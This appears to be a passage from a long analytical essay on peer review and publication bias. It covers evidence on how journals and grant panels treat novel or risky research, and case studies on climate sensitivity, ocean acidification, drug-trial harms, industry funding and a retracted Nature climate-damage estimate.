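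Leaving out papers that were never published could make a journal appear to favor novelty when it doesn't. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 ordinary manuscripts and accepts 20 of each. Other journals later publish 40 of the rejected novel papers and 50 of the rejected ordinary ones. Among published papers alone, the journal accepted 20 of 60 novel papers (33%) and 20 of 70 ordinary ones (29%). That gap of 4.8 points is almost as large as the 5.9 points in the real study.

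Teplitskiy and colleagues doubted that the missing papers had severely biased their results. They had the original manuscripts for some *Cell* submissions, and novelty measured from those also predicted acceptance. This supports the finding for *Cell*, where the preference for novelty was strongest, but the evidence for the other journals is weaker.

An earlier study of published papers seems to point the other way. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes a 2017 study by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, which identified papers that cited pairs of journals no earlier paper had cited together. These papers appeared in journals with lower impact factors. They were more likely than other papers to become highly cited, but also to receive few or no citations, and the successful ones took longer to gain recognition.

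Both findings can be true. Researchers may send novel papers to lesser journals without trying the best ones, which would look the same as rejection in a study of published papers. Citing two journals that nobody has cited together before is also a more extreme kind of novelty than citing an unusual pair. In addition, the impact factor counts only citations made soon after publication, so a journal that published many slow-starting papers would have a lower impact factor however carefully it chose them.

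### Novel proposals and applicants

Grant reviewers seem less welcoming. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on diseases of the hormone system. The organisers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. The top 12 won $2,500 each and improved their chances in a second round worth $1 million.

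A librarian described each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. A proposal's novelty was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after allowing for topic, length and the author's record. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty improved the score.

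*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the analysis, estimated that one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered the ranking by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. Doubts about feasibility seemed to account for only a minority of the penalty.

The experimenters could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so the most novel proposals may have been worse in ways the analysis missed. The estimate also used only 689 of the 2,130 ratings, because Boudreau and colleagues had full background data only for the medical school's own applicants. At about 14 ratings per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, which is a small sample for estimating the effect of novelty, since novelty varies by proposal.

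The random assignment gives better evidence on how evaluators' expertise affects their scores. Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal rated it about a point lower than those whose research was furthest from it. If they were protecting their own theories, they should have been hardest on proposals that were both novel and close to their work, but Boudreau and colleagues found no such pattern. Specialists probably gave lower scores because they noticed more faults. Toxicologists might therefore rate the solvent proposal lower than outsiders would, even if they had no stake in the solvent being safe.

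Grant reviewers seem to give more weight to a proposal's faults than to its merits. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave scientists mock reviewers' comments that varied the risks and weaknesses of a proposal. The risks predicted the scientists' scores more strongly than the proposal's strengths did. An unfamiliar project gives reviewers more to worry about, so it could score poorly even if nobody dislikes novelty.

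Studies of public funders have often measured the applicant's novelty instead of the proposal's. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025) examined the European Research Council (ERC), which the European Commission set up in 2007 to support high-risk, high-gain research. Applicants who had published highly novel work were less likely to win grants, even if their papers were among the most cited. The penalty was larger for early-career researchers, except those at leading institutions, who faced none. According to Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim*, the analysis also found that panels were overwhelmed with proposals and took short cuts. If so, panels may have used an applicant's institution to judge quickly whether an unusual record was a good sign.

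Young researchers who were refused European Research Council grants went on to publish less work that was highly novel than those who won them, perhaps to prepare a safer application. Patrick Brown said he had similarly shaped a climate science paper to suit what he thought editors wanted.

Similar studies elsewhere have had mixed results. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) found that scientists with a record of novel work were more likely to apply to a leading Swiss funding programme, but received lower ratings and fewer grants. Franzoni and Veugelers report that in France such researchers were also more likely to apply, but no more likely to win. All these studies share a weakness, which is that a scientist known for novel work may still submit a cautious proposal.

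A recent study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, measured novelty in the proposals themselves. Reviewers first scored each proposal independently, and a panel then met to recommend winners. Franzoni, who co-wrote the study, and Veugelers report that individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel meetings, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than others with the same average score. The average success rate was 21.4%, so the penalty cut a novel proposal's chances by 7% to 9%.

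This is the reverse of what happened at the journals, where editors' decisions favoured novelty more than the reviews alone would suggest. An editor can back an unusual paper that only one reviewer liked, while a panel seeking agreement may drop a proposal when one member raises a serious doubt. But panel members may also find real faults that individual reviewers missed.

### Risky grants and their renewal

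A novel project isn't necessarily risky. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The idea contradicted decades of medical belief, but testing it was fairly simple. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed stomach inflammation.

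To separate risk from novelty, Azoulay and Greenblatt studied 103,164 funding cycles of the standard NIH research grant between 1980 and 2015. Scientists can apply to renew a grant that is ending, and 45.2% of the cycles led to a renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt judged each grant's risk using four measures based on the papers it had produced.

| Measure of risk | How they calculated it | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest tenth |
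|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Gap in citation ranking between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | How often later papers cited the grant's most disruptive paper without citing the work it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs that the scientist had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs that no other funded scientist in the same review area had proposed to study | 4.0 points lower |

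They also measured a grant's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had first appeared in the medical literature within the previous three years. Novel grants were more likely to be renewed, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. Controlling for novelty made little difference to that penalty.

These measures judge how much risk a scientist took by the project's results, so they may also reflect poor work. A grant counts as having extreme outcomes only if at least one of its papers attracted far fewer citations than another, and reviewers could reasonably hold a weak paper against it. The penalties remained after adjusting for the number of papers and the journals' standing, though some shrank. Projects that failed without producing any papers are missing, which probably makes the penalty look smaller than it was.

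Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the NIH's penalty for risk was too large, though some penalty may be sensible because a funder has to turn down many good projects. On most measures, the penalty was greater for researchers on their first such grant, whose prospects are hardest to judge and from whom a funder has the most to learn. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones also later produced papers that patents cited more often. This would be expected if panels had held risky grants to a higher standard, but for extreme outcomes the pattern reversed once Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the earlier cycle's productivity. Patents are also a poor guide to the value of research on hazards, since a finding that a solvent damages kidneys could save many lives without leading to an invention.

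Two differences between the studies may explain why novelty was rewarded at the NIH but penalized at the medical school. Both studies measured novelty using pairs of medical keywords, but Boudreau and colleagues counted only pairs that nobody had yet published, while Azoulay and Greenblatt included pairs that other scientists might have been using for up to three years. The NIH renewal panels could also see papers from the earlier grant cycle, which gave them some evidence that the novel approach worked.

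### Why the timing of review might matter

Kevin Gross, a statistician, and Carl Bergstrom, a biologist, have proposed an explanation for why journals might welcome the kind of project that funders avoid. Their model, in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, does not require reviewers to be prejudiced. It assumes that scientists value a study for how much it changes beliefs. Before anyone knows the result, its value is an average over the possible outcomes:

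value of study = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of the change in belief it would cause)

People who disagree about the probabilities will disagree about the value. One measure Gross and Bergstrom use for the second term is the square of the change in probability. Suppose a study would show for certain whether the solvent is harmful. Toxicologists think there is a 5% chance that it is, while the epidemiologist thinks there is a 90% chance. A finding of harm would raise the toxicologists' estimate from 5% to 100%, and the square of that change is 0.95², or about 0.90. A finding of no harm would lower their estimate from 5% to zero, for a squared change of only 0.0025.

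The epidemiologist puts the probability of finding harm at 0.9, so she values the study at 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.0025, or about 0.81. A grant panel of toxicologists puts that probability at 0.05 and values the study at 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.0025, or about 0.05. She thinks the study will overturn the field's view, while the panel thinks it will almost certainly confirm it. If she completes the study anyway and finds harm, journal reviewers who share the panel's views will value the result at 0.90. Her private belief doesn't help her win the grant, but it helps her choose a study she can publish.

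Grant reviewers' choices also depend on whose beliefs they hope to change. Gross and Bergstrom imagine that 70% of scientists are certain there is no life on Mars and 30% are certain there is. Reviewers who care only about what they would learn themselves would give a decisive test no value, because each is already sure of the answer. If they care about the share of colleagues the test would surprise, the majority will value it at 0.3 and the minority at 0.7, a weighted average of 0.42. A funder might therefore get more adventurous research by asking reviewers how much a project would teach the whole field.

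Claims that a field considers almost certainly false fare worse in the model. Most studies are not conclusive, and reviewers may attribute a very surprising result to chance. The earlier solvent result, which raised a doubtful toxicologist's confidence only from 1% to about 9%, would raise a less doubtful one's from 20% to about 71%. By the squared measure, the less doubtful toxicologist would find the result about 40 times as valuable. Gross and Bergstrom therefore expect scientists to avoid questions that their field regards as settled, even if they strongly disagree with the consensus.

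They also warn that Registered Reports may discourage studies that most specialists expect to fail, because reviewing a study before its results are known makes journal review more like grant review.

### How well the model fits the evidence

The model fits the broad pattern that reviewers and panels judging plans tended to penalise novelty, while editors judging finished papers tended to reward it. Teplitskiy and colleagues offer the model as a reason their results differ from those of grant studies. The reward for novelty in NIH renewals also fits, because those panels had seen the results of earlier work.

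The model concerns how reviewers value a project, so the Novo Nordisk Foundation's individual reviewers should have scored novel proposals lower. They did not, and the penalty appeared only after the panels met. Gross and Bergstrom had suggested that panel discussion might help ambitious projects by revealing disagreements that a study could resolve. The Danish result does not refute this, because a novel proposal is not necessarily one that reviewers disagree about, but it does suggest that how groups reach decisions matters as well as the timing of review.

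The model also does not easily explain the penalty for risk at the NIH. Disruptive papers have changed what other scientists cite, and some of that change should have been visible by the time of renewal. Yet grants that produced such papers were renewed less often, although the most disruptive grants did somewhat better than those just below them. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* offers an explanation that does not depend on when review happens. Nobody can verify how much risk a scientist took or how hard they worked, so a bold project that failed can look the same as a lazy one. If institutions reward success to encourage effort, they will also discourage worthwhile risks.

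Journals may look more welcoming to novel work than funders do because failed projects are rarely submitted to them. Suppose 100 novel and 100 ordinary projects are funded, and 40 of the novel ones and 80 of the ordinary ones produce a clear result and are submitted. If a journal accepts half of the novel manuscripts and 40% of the ordinary ones, it will publish 20 novel studies and 32 ordinary ones. An ordinary project is still more likely to be published, even though the journal favours novelty. None of the studies cited here followed the same projects from proposal to publication, so they cannot show whether reviewers' attitudes differ between the two stages or failed projects have just dropped out.

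Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that their model leaves out competition for limited money and journal space, and that reviewers in heated disputes may prefer results that support their own side. Mahoney's behaviourists showed this preference. Their field was under challenge, and they gave low marks to a result against it that should have been valuable by the model's standard. The model describes how fair-minded reviewers could still discourage unconventional projects. Where reviewers are not fair-minded, the advantage of already having results may be much smaller.

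### What the measures leave out

None of these measures shows whether a paper contradicts its field. Two studies of the solvent with the same design, one finding kidney disease and the other none, would probably cite the same toxicology and kidney medicine journals and have the same keywords. Their computed novelty scores would then be the same, even though most toxicologists would find one result shocking and the other dull.

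"Standing out" measures whether scientists study topics that other funded scientists do not, rather than whether they disagree with them. A scientist who asks an obscure question that nobody has an opinion about would score high, while one who repeats a famous experiment and gets the opposite result could score low. Disruption comes closer to measuring whether work overturned earlier beliefs, but a better laboratory method can displace older papers without contradicting them. Nobody can calculate disruption when a paper is submitted, because it depends on years of later citations.

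Newer methods search the text of papers for words and phrases that have never appeared before. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, these methods identify Nobel Prize-winning papers better than citation measures do. But a new claim, such as "this solvent damages kidneys" or "this solvent is safe", often contains no new vocabulary.

Reviewers' impressions of a paper's novelty depend partly on how the work is presented. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, used a language model to find promotional sentences in 15,328 papers from *Nature Communications* and compared them with the reviews. Among highly novel papers, those with stronger promotional language received more positive comments on their novelty. All of the papers were accepted, so the comparison cannot show whether promotion improves the chance of publication. It does suggest that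 reviewers' judgments of novelty differ somewhat from computed measures of it.

The measures are even less able to pick out alarming findings. A paper with an unusual combination of references may report a cure, a hazard or a new way to date manuscripts. Editors at *Cell* could favor novelty and still avoid frightening results, or seek them out, and the data would not show which. The studies are therefore only weak evidence about what would happen to the epidemiologist's manuscript. They are more informative about her grant application, because Gross and Bergstrom's argument applies to any project whose outcome reviewers think they already know. Even there, nobody has tested the argument on claims that contradict a field.

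A better study would have specialists read each claim without knowing what the journal or funder decided. Before seeing the evidence, they would estimate how likely the claim was and judge whether it implied more or less harm than the usual estimate. Other specialists would rate the methods without seeing the results. Researchers could then take equally well-designed studies and compare decisions on those that agreed with the field or contradicted it, and on those that were alarming or reassuring. Recording the full range of estimates of how likely each claim was would also let researchers test Gross and Bergstrom's model, which predicts different treatment for a claim that everyone doubts and one that divides the field.

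To detect a drop in acceptance from 32% to 26%, the study would need about 900 papers that contradicted their field and at least as many that did not. If only one submitted paper in fifty contradicted its field, researchers would have to screen about 45,000 to find 900. A language model could do the first screening, leaving specialists to judge a few thousand.

Access to the records may be harder to arrange. Teplitskiy and colleagues needed separate agreements with two publishers, and they still lacked the text of most rejected manuscripts. The NIH does not usually give researchers its unsuccessful applications, and it destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect confidentiality. Researchers would need the unsuccessful applications, and would have to trace what became of the projects, to find out whether a dissenting idea failed at the funding stage, in the laboratory or at a journal.

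## Whether publication bias makes the record more alarming or less

Funders and journals seldom release the work they reject, but the results they publish can show signs of what is missing.

Suppose a solvent causes one extra case of kidney disease a year among every thousand exposed workers. Many small teams each estimate this number with a standard error of 1, so their estimates mostly fall between −1 and 3. If journals publish only the estimates above 1.96, which are the statistically significant ones, then:

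share of studies published = P(Z > 1.96 − 1) ≈ 17%

average published estimate = 1 + φ(0.96) ÷ P(Z > 0.96) ≈ 2.5

Here Z is a random draw from the standard bell curve. φ(0.96) is the height of that curve 0.96 standard deviations from its centre, about 0.25. A toxicologist who read every published paper would think the solvent causes two and a half times as much disease as it does.

The same numbers could describe a drug that prevents one death a year among every thousand patients. Journals would again publish 17% of the studies, and doctors would think the drug two and a half times as effective as it is. This exaggeration would occur even if editors had no preference for bad or good news. If they published significant results in either direction, the average published estimate would still be 2.45, because only about one study in 650 would find a significant effect in the wrong direction.

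Larger studies mostly remove the problem. With a standard error of 0.25, about 98% of the studies would be significant, and their average estimate would be 1.01. But if the solvent were harmless, 2.5% of the small studies would pass the threshold, with an average estimate of 2.3, and every published result would be a false alarm.

Publication bias can also make a danger look smaller. If the solvent's makers ran the small studies and withheld every significant finding of harm, 83% of the studies would still be published, so the literature would look nearly complete. But their average would be 0.7, which understates the danger by 30%. Whether publication bias makes a field more alarming therefore depends largely on what its researchers and funders hope to find.

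### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A higher value is always worse news, so a preference for publishing high estimates would make the record more alarming.

Reckova and Irsova (2015), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Anthropogenic Climate Change*, collected 48 estimates of climate sensitivity from 16 studies published between 2001 and 2013. The estimates ranged from 0.7 to 10.4°C and averaged 3.27°C. Less precise estimates tended to be higher, and almost none were both low and imprecise. Reckova and Irsova concluded that researchers or editors had held back low estimates. After correcting for this, they put the true value between 1.4 and 2.3°C and preferred a figure of 1.6°C, about half the published average.

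That conflicts with later assessments. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, entirely above the corrected range. The panel drew on several kinds of evidence, including ancient climates, cloud physics and recent temperature records.

A lopsided funnel is also what one would expect here even if no study were missing. In simplified form:

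climate sensitivity = 3.7 ÷ extra heat the Earth sheds per degree of warming

The 3.7 is roughly the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps. Suppose the true amount shed per degree is 1.23, which makes the sensitivity 3.0°C. One study estimates 0.93 and another 1.53, so they miss by the same amount in opposite directions, and each has a standard error of 0.3. Dividing 3.7 by these estimates gives a sensitivity of 4.0°C with a lower margin of error of about 1.0°C for the first study, and 2.4°C with a lower margin of about 0.4°C for the second. The higher estimate now looks less precise. A line drawn through the two points, as in the usual test for a lopsided funnel, would adjust the sensitivity to about 1.3°C, even though the true value is 3.0°C and both studies were published.

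Reckova and Irsova's data show signs of this problem. They had to discard one estimate because it was infinite, and five others had no finite upper limit, which can happen when a study's data are consistent with the Earth shedding no extra heat as it warms. They tested whether lopsided margins of error explained the pattern and found no significant evidence that they did. But in the example above, the lower margin already rises with the estimate, so adding a measure of lopsidedness would not remove the link between the two.

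They also argued that, without selection, chance should have produced at least a few negative estimates. A negative sensitivity would mean that the planet cools when carbon dioxide traps more heat, and many methods exclude that from the start. Some selective reporting may still have occurred, since researchers could choose whether to report the mean or the median, which is usually lower. But the study is only weak evidence of this, and its corrected range should not replace the assessed one.

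Reckova and Irsova also cite Tomas Havranek and colleagues, who found selective reporting in estimates of the social cost of carbon, the economic damage from emitting a little more carbon dioxide. Those estimates depend partly on climate sensitivity.

### Effects that shrank

There is better evidence that early research on ocean acidification and fish was too alarming. Oceans become more acidic as they absorb carbon dioxide. In 2009 and 2010, three papers in prestigious journals reported that this would drastically change the behaviour of coral reef fish. Early experiments suggested, for example, that fish in acidified water could no longer recognise the smell of predators. The findings reached the White House and led to millions of dollars of further research.

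Clements, Sundin and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis reveals an extreme "decline effect" in the impacts of ocean acidification*, pooled 91 studies of fish behaviour. They measured each effect as a logarithm:

effect = ln(average in acidified water ÷ average in ordinary water)

Clements and colleagues then ignored the sign of each effect, so that a rise and a fall of the same proportion counted equally. The average effect was above 5 in 2009 and 2010, about a 150-fold difference. After 2015 it was below 0.5, less than a 1.7-fold difference. The decline remained when they looked only at warm-water species, only at behaviour involving smell, or only at larvae, so a shift towards hardier fish or different behaviours did not explain it.

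Small samples probably contributed. Of the 15 studies with an average effect above 1, 13 used fewer than 30 fish per treatment. The largest effects also tended to appear in the most prominent journals and to attract the most citations. One would expect this pattern if editors favoured striking results and small studies needed large estimates to stand out.

But much of the decline came from one group of researchers. When Clements and colleagues removed the 41 studies that involved lead investigators of the first three papers, the remaining studies showed no decline between 2012 and 2019. None of them dated from before 2012, so there were no early results from other teams to compare. Other scientists have questioned the validity of some of the group's work. If the early measurements were wrong, journals may have spread the error by favouring striking papers, but they did not create it by leaving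 out null results.

One of those investigators, Philip Munday, disputed the analysis in *Reanalysis shows there is not an extreme decline effect* (2022). He blamed the way Clements and colleagues had handled zeros, along with missing studies and errors in the data. The logarithm of a ratio with a zero in it is undefined, so an analyst has to replace the zero with a small number. If fish spend none of their time near a predator's smell in ordinary water and 90% in acidified water, replacing the zero with 1% gives an effect of 4.5, while replacing it with 0.01% gives 9.1. Zeros were more common in the early experiments, so the choice of replacement could have exaggerated the decline.

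Clements, Sundin and colleagues (2023) replied in *Extreme original data yield extreme decline effects* that Munday's own version still showed one of the strongest declines known in ecology. The dispute is therefore mostly about how extreme the decline was.

It is less clear how much danger remains. Clements and colleagues concluded that acidification has a negligible direct effect on fish behaviour. In *Recalibrating the significance of the decline effect in fish ocean acidification research*, Esbaugh (2023) objected that an effect can decline without becoming negligible, and pointed to evidence about the biological mechanisms. The averages cannot settle this because they ignore the sign of each effect. Chance differences between tanks would keep them above zero even if acidification did nothing.

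An alarming effect can also remain substantial after correction for publication bias. In a 2022 paper, Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies of whether lead pollution increases crime. They found that publication bias had led the literature to overstate the effect. After correcting for this, they still concluded that lead increases crime, and that falling lead pollution might account for 7% to 28% of the fall in homicide in the United States. That was a smaller share than some researchers had thought, but the effect on crime was still a reason to remove lead from petrol and paint. Lead also damages children's brains, which this analysis did not consider.

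### Climate papers and their abstracts

Christian Harlos and his colleagues looked for missing results more broadly in their 2017 study of marine life, which the Cato Institute cited as evidence of bias in climate science. They drew funnel plots for three periods, using 1,154 experimental results from 120 articles in 31 journals, and found no gap where the statistically insignificant results should have been, even among small studies.

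Effects were larger in abstracts than in the main text, as the Cato Institute stressed. In journals with an impact factor above 9, the average effect was 5.27 standard deviations in abstracts and 2.65 in the main text. In the less prominent journals, the averages were 2.04 and 1.60. The most prominent journals therefore published larger effects and also gave the largest ones more emphasis. The 5.27 average is imprecise because it is based on only 45 results, but even the low end of its range is above the main-text average.

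The Cato Institute described these findings as another reason for the US government to re-examine its climate assessments, including those behind the Environmental Protection Agency's endangerment finding, the agency's formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Cato described the search for missing results in milder terms than the paper's title, which says there is no evidence of publication bias in climate change science.

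The Cato Institute's argument works only if the assessments rely on abstracts and the abstracts exaggerate in the alarming direction. The study establishes neither. Scientists who write an assessment can use the full results, and the endangerment finding rests on far more than experiments with marine animals. Harlos and his colleagues also turned every negative effect into a positive one before averaging, so a large effect counted the same whether warmer water made a species grow faster or slower. An abstract that emphasised faster growth would also have counted as exaggerated.

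That step also limits the reassuring half of the study. The funnel plots could reveal that small effects were missing, but not that journals had preferred harmful effects to beneficial ones of the same size. Published results can also be wrong even when none are missing. The articles included work on ocean acidification from the years when journals were publishing the very large effects on fish, and a funnel plot with no gaps could not have predicted that later experiments would find much smaller ones.

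### Harms that drug trials leave out

Side effects can go unreported because they spoil the result a drug's makers hoped for, or just because a journal article is short.

*Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 comparisons of published and unpublished reports. An adverse event is any harm during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Some comparisons matched a trial's journal article with an unpublished document from the same trial, such as the company's full report. In those, a median of 46% of articles contained information about adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished documents. Readers who relied on the articles alone would have missed a median of 64% of the events, with a range of 43% to 100%.

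This is strong evidence that harms go unreported, but it does not mean that doctors underestimate each drug's relative risk by 64%. Golder and colleagues also found 20 meta-analyses that had estimated the risks with and without unpublished data. Adding the unpublished data usually made the estimates more precise, but in most cases did not markedly change their direction or statistical significance.

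Both findings make sense if articles leave out events from the treated and untreated groups alike. Suppose a trial gives 1,000 patients a drug and 1,000 a placebo, and 40 patients on the drug and 20 on the placebo have a heart attack. The drug doubles the risk, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.4. If the article reports only half the events in each group, the counts are 20 and 10. The drug still appears to double the risk, but the interval now runs from about 0.9 to 4.3, so the result is no longer significant. The apparent number of extra heart attacks also falls from 20 to 10 per thousand patients, and a reader could easily conclude that the drug is safe.

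Golder and colleagues acknowledge that the 28 comparisons may be a biased sample, because researchers who find a large discrepancy have more reason to publish. Most of the comparisons also concerned a single drug or class of drugs.

*Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* found a similar gap in 202 trials with both a journal article and an entry in a US government registry. The registry entries mentioned serious adverse events in 99% of the trials, and the articles in 71%. Researchers report these events to the registry on a standard form, but they choose what to put in an article. Some omissions could make a drug look worse, however. About 15% of the articles reported only statistically significant adverse events. As with the small solvent studies, the events that pass this test will tend to be those whose frequency was exaggerated by chance.

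Studies can also omit harms for reasons other than commercial pressure. *Harms of massage in persons with cancer or receiving treatment for cancer*, a 2026 review, found that 34 intervention studies, more than half of those it examined, reported nothing about adverse events. Only one explicitly reported how severe they were. Massage has no manufacturer with a patent to protect, so many of these researchers may not have thought to look for harm.

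### Who pays for safety research

Funding makes more difference when a company's product is under suspicion. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other 75. Differences in the quality of the reviews did not explain the gap.

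Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes found a similar split in 2005 among animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. None of the 11 industry-funded studies reported a significant effect, while 94 of the 104 government-funded ones did. Industry could have produced its result without hiding any data, because some of its studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to hormones, and bisphenol A acts like a hormone.

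The government-funded figure is also somewhat suspect. If the chemical has a modest effect and the studies were small, fewer than 90% of them should have reached significance. In the solvent example, only 17% would have. Academics may see little reason to publish when they find no effect, and companies may withhold studies that do find one. Published academic papers would then overstate the harm and company papers would understate it, so a simple average might not be close to the truth.

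### Comparing whole fields

Bartoš and colleagues used the same method to compare four fields. For each meta-analysis, they combined several models of how selection might work and gave more weight to those that fitted the data better. They also estimated the probability that an effect existed, starting from even odds.

| Field | Meta-analyses | Average published effect ÷ average corrected effect | Median probability of an effect, before and after correction |
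|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 67,386 | 1.62 | 38.0%, 29.7% |
| Environmental sciences | 199 | 1.78 | 99.8%, 70.7% |
| Psychology | 605 | 1.39 | 98.9%, 55.7% |
| Economics | 327 | 2.16 | 99.9%, 29.7% |

The published effects were too large in every field, and economics had the greatest relative exaggeration. The figure for the environmental sciences is uncertain, plausibly between 1.42 and 2.13. Individual meta-analyses also varied widely. In the environmental sciences, 32.2% had at least moderate evidence of selection, and 12.6% had at least moderate evidence against it.

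These ratios do not show whether exaggeration makes the record more alarming or less. One environmental meta-analysis might estimate how much a pesticide harms bees, and another how much a nature reserve helps birds. Exaggerating the harm would be alarming and exaggerating the benefit would be reassuring, but both would raise the average ratio.

Bartoš and colleagues analysed every kind of outcome, including side effects. They note that researchers may have no interest in finding significant adverse events, or may even have an incentive not to find them. They suggest that the usual selection may be absent from such outcomes, which could partly explain why medicine looked less biased. But their models assume that any selection favours significant or larger effects, so they were poorly suited to detecting whether significant harms were left out.

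### A retracted estimate of climate damage

In April 2024 *Nature* published an unusually alarming economic forecast. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, estimated that climate change would leave global income 19% lower by mid-century than it would otherwise be, even if countries immediately made drastic cuts to emissions. According to Retraction Watch (2025), they put the cost at $38 trillion a year by 2049. They also projected a loss of 62% by 2100 if emissions stayed high, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates.

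The paper was the second most mentioned climate paper in the media that year, by a Carbon Brief count cited in Pielke's *Too Big to Fail*. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, based new estimates of economic damage on it, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

Kotz and colleagues had compared economic growth with past weather in an average of about 20 regions per country. This gave them far more observations than earlier researchers, who had mostly used national figures. In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques.

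One, by Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, found that the result depended heavily on Uzbekistan. According to the Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the country's data for 1995 to 1999 had been wrongly converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that allow for local prices. The figures for later years came from another source, so Uzbekistan's economy seemed to jump between 1999 and 2000, and the model was fitted as if weather could explain the jump. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss by 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Top Journal Retracts Study Predicting Catastrophic Climate Toll*.

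One country could matter this much because small differences in growth add up. Spread evenly over 75 years, a 62% loss amounts to about 1.3 percentage points less growth a year, and a 23% loss to about 0.35 points. A reviewer might see nothing implausible in an estimate that is off by one point a year, even though that error nearly triples the projected loss by 2100.

The other critique came from a researcher affiliated with the Potsdam Institute itself. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, argued that Kotz and colleagues had treated neighbouring regions as if they provided separate evidence. Regions in the same country tend to boom and slump together. After allowing for the weather, the correlation between their growth rates was 0.65 on average. For a simple average, the number of independent regions that n correlated ones are worth is:

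n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.65, 20 regions provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, so dividing a country into 20 parts adds much less information than it seems to. When Schötz allowed for this correlation, the effect of average temperature was no longer significant. The original paper found that the damage from high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049, but in the corrected analysis the two were not distinguishable before 2100.

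Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism. They corrected the Uzbek data, added statistical controls and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The central estimate for mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. The estimated chance that climate damage would cost more by mid-century than building resilience fell from 99% to 91%, according to St. John (2025), in *Researchers slightly lower study's estimate of drop in global income*. The new central estimate reflects both the corrected data and the added controls, so it does not show how much the Uzbek error alone changed the result.

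According to Retraction Watch, Schötz still objected that regions can share an economy without being close together. Kotz and colleagues replied that the correlations faded with distance. In Schötz's analysis, correlations between regions in different countries fell from 0.17 within 1,000 kilometres to about zero beyond, but those between regions in the same country were almost the same within that distance (0.65) as beyond it (0.66). A method that ignores correlations beyond 500 kilometres will therefore still overstate how much independent evidence large countries provide.

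*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the three researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. *Retraction Note* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2025) gives the Uzbek data and the correlation between regions as reasons. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) said the researchers would submit a new version for peer review. As of early December 2026, no journal appears to have published it.

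Peer reviewers had missed both problems, and central bankers had used the results before anyone published a correction. But the researchers had released their data and code, so critics could rerun the analysis. The critics were also not trying to dismiss climate change. Hsiang had co-written a 2015 paper in *Nature* that projected a loss of roughly 23% by 2100, close to what the new method gave without Uzbekistan. Kotz and colleagues agreed that the Uzbek data were wrong, so that criticism doesn't rest only on the word of Hsiang, who could be suspected of defending his own estimate.

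The paper suggests how a preference for large results could favour alarming errors. If mistakes in economic data are as likely to shrink an estimate as to inflate it, a journal that favours striking numbers will publish more of the inflated estimates, even if its reviewers are equally bad at spotting both kinds of mistake. A single paper cannot show that *Nature* prefers alarming errors, and nobody knows whether the journal would have accepted this one if an error had brought its forecast below earlier estimates.

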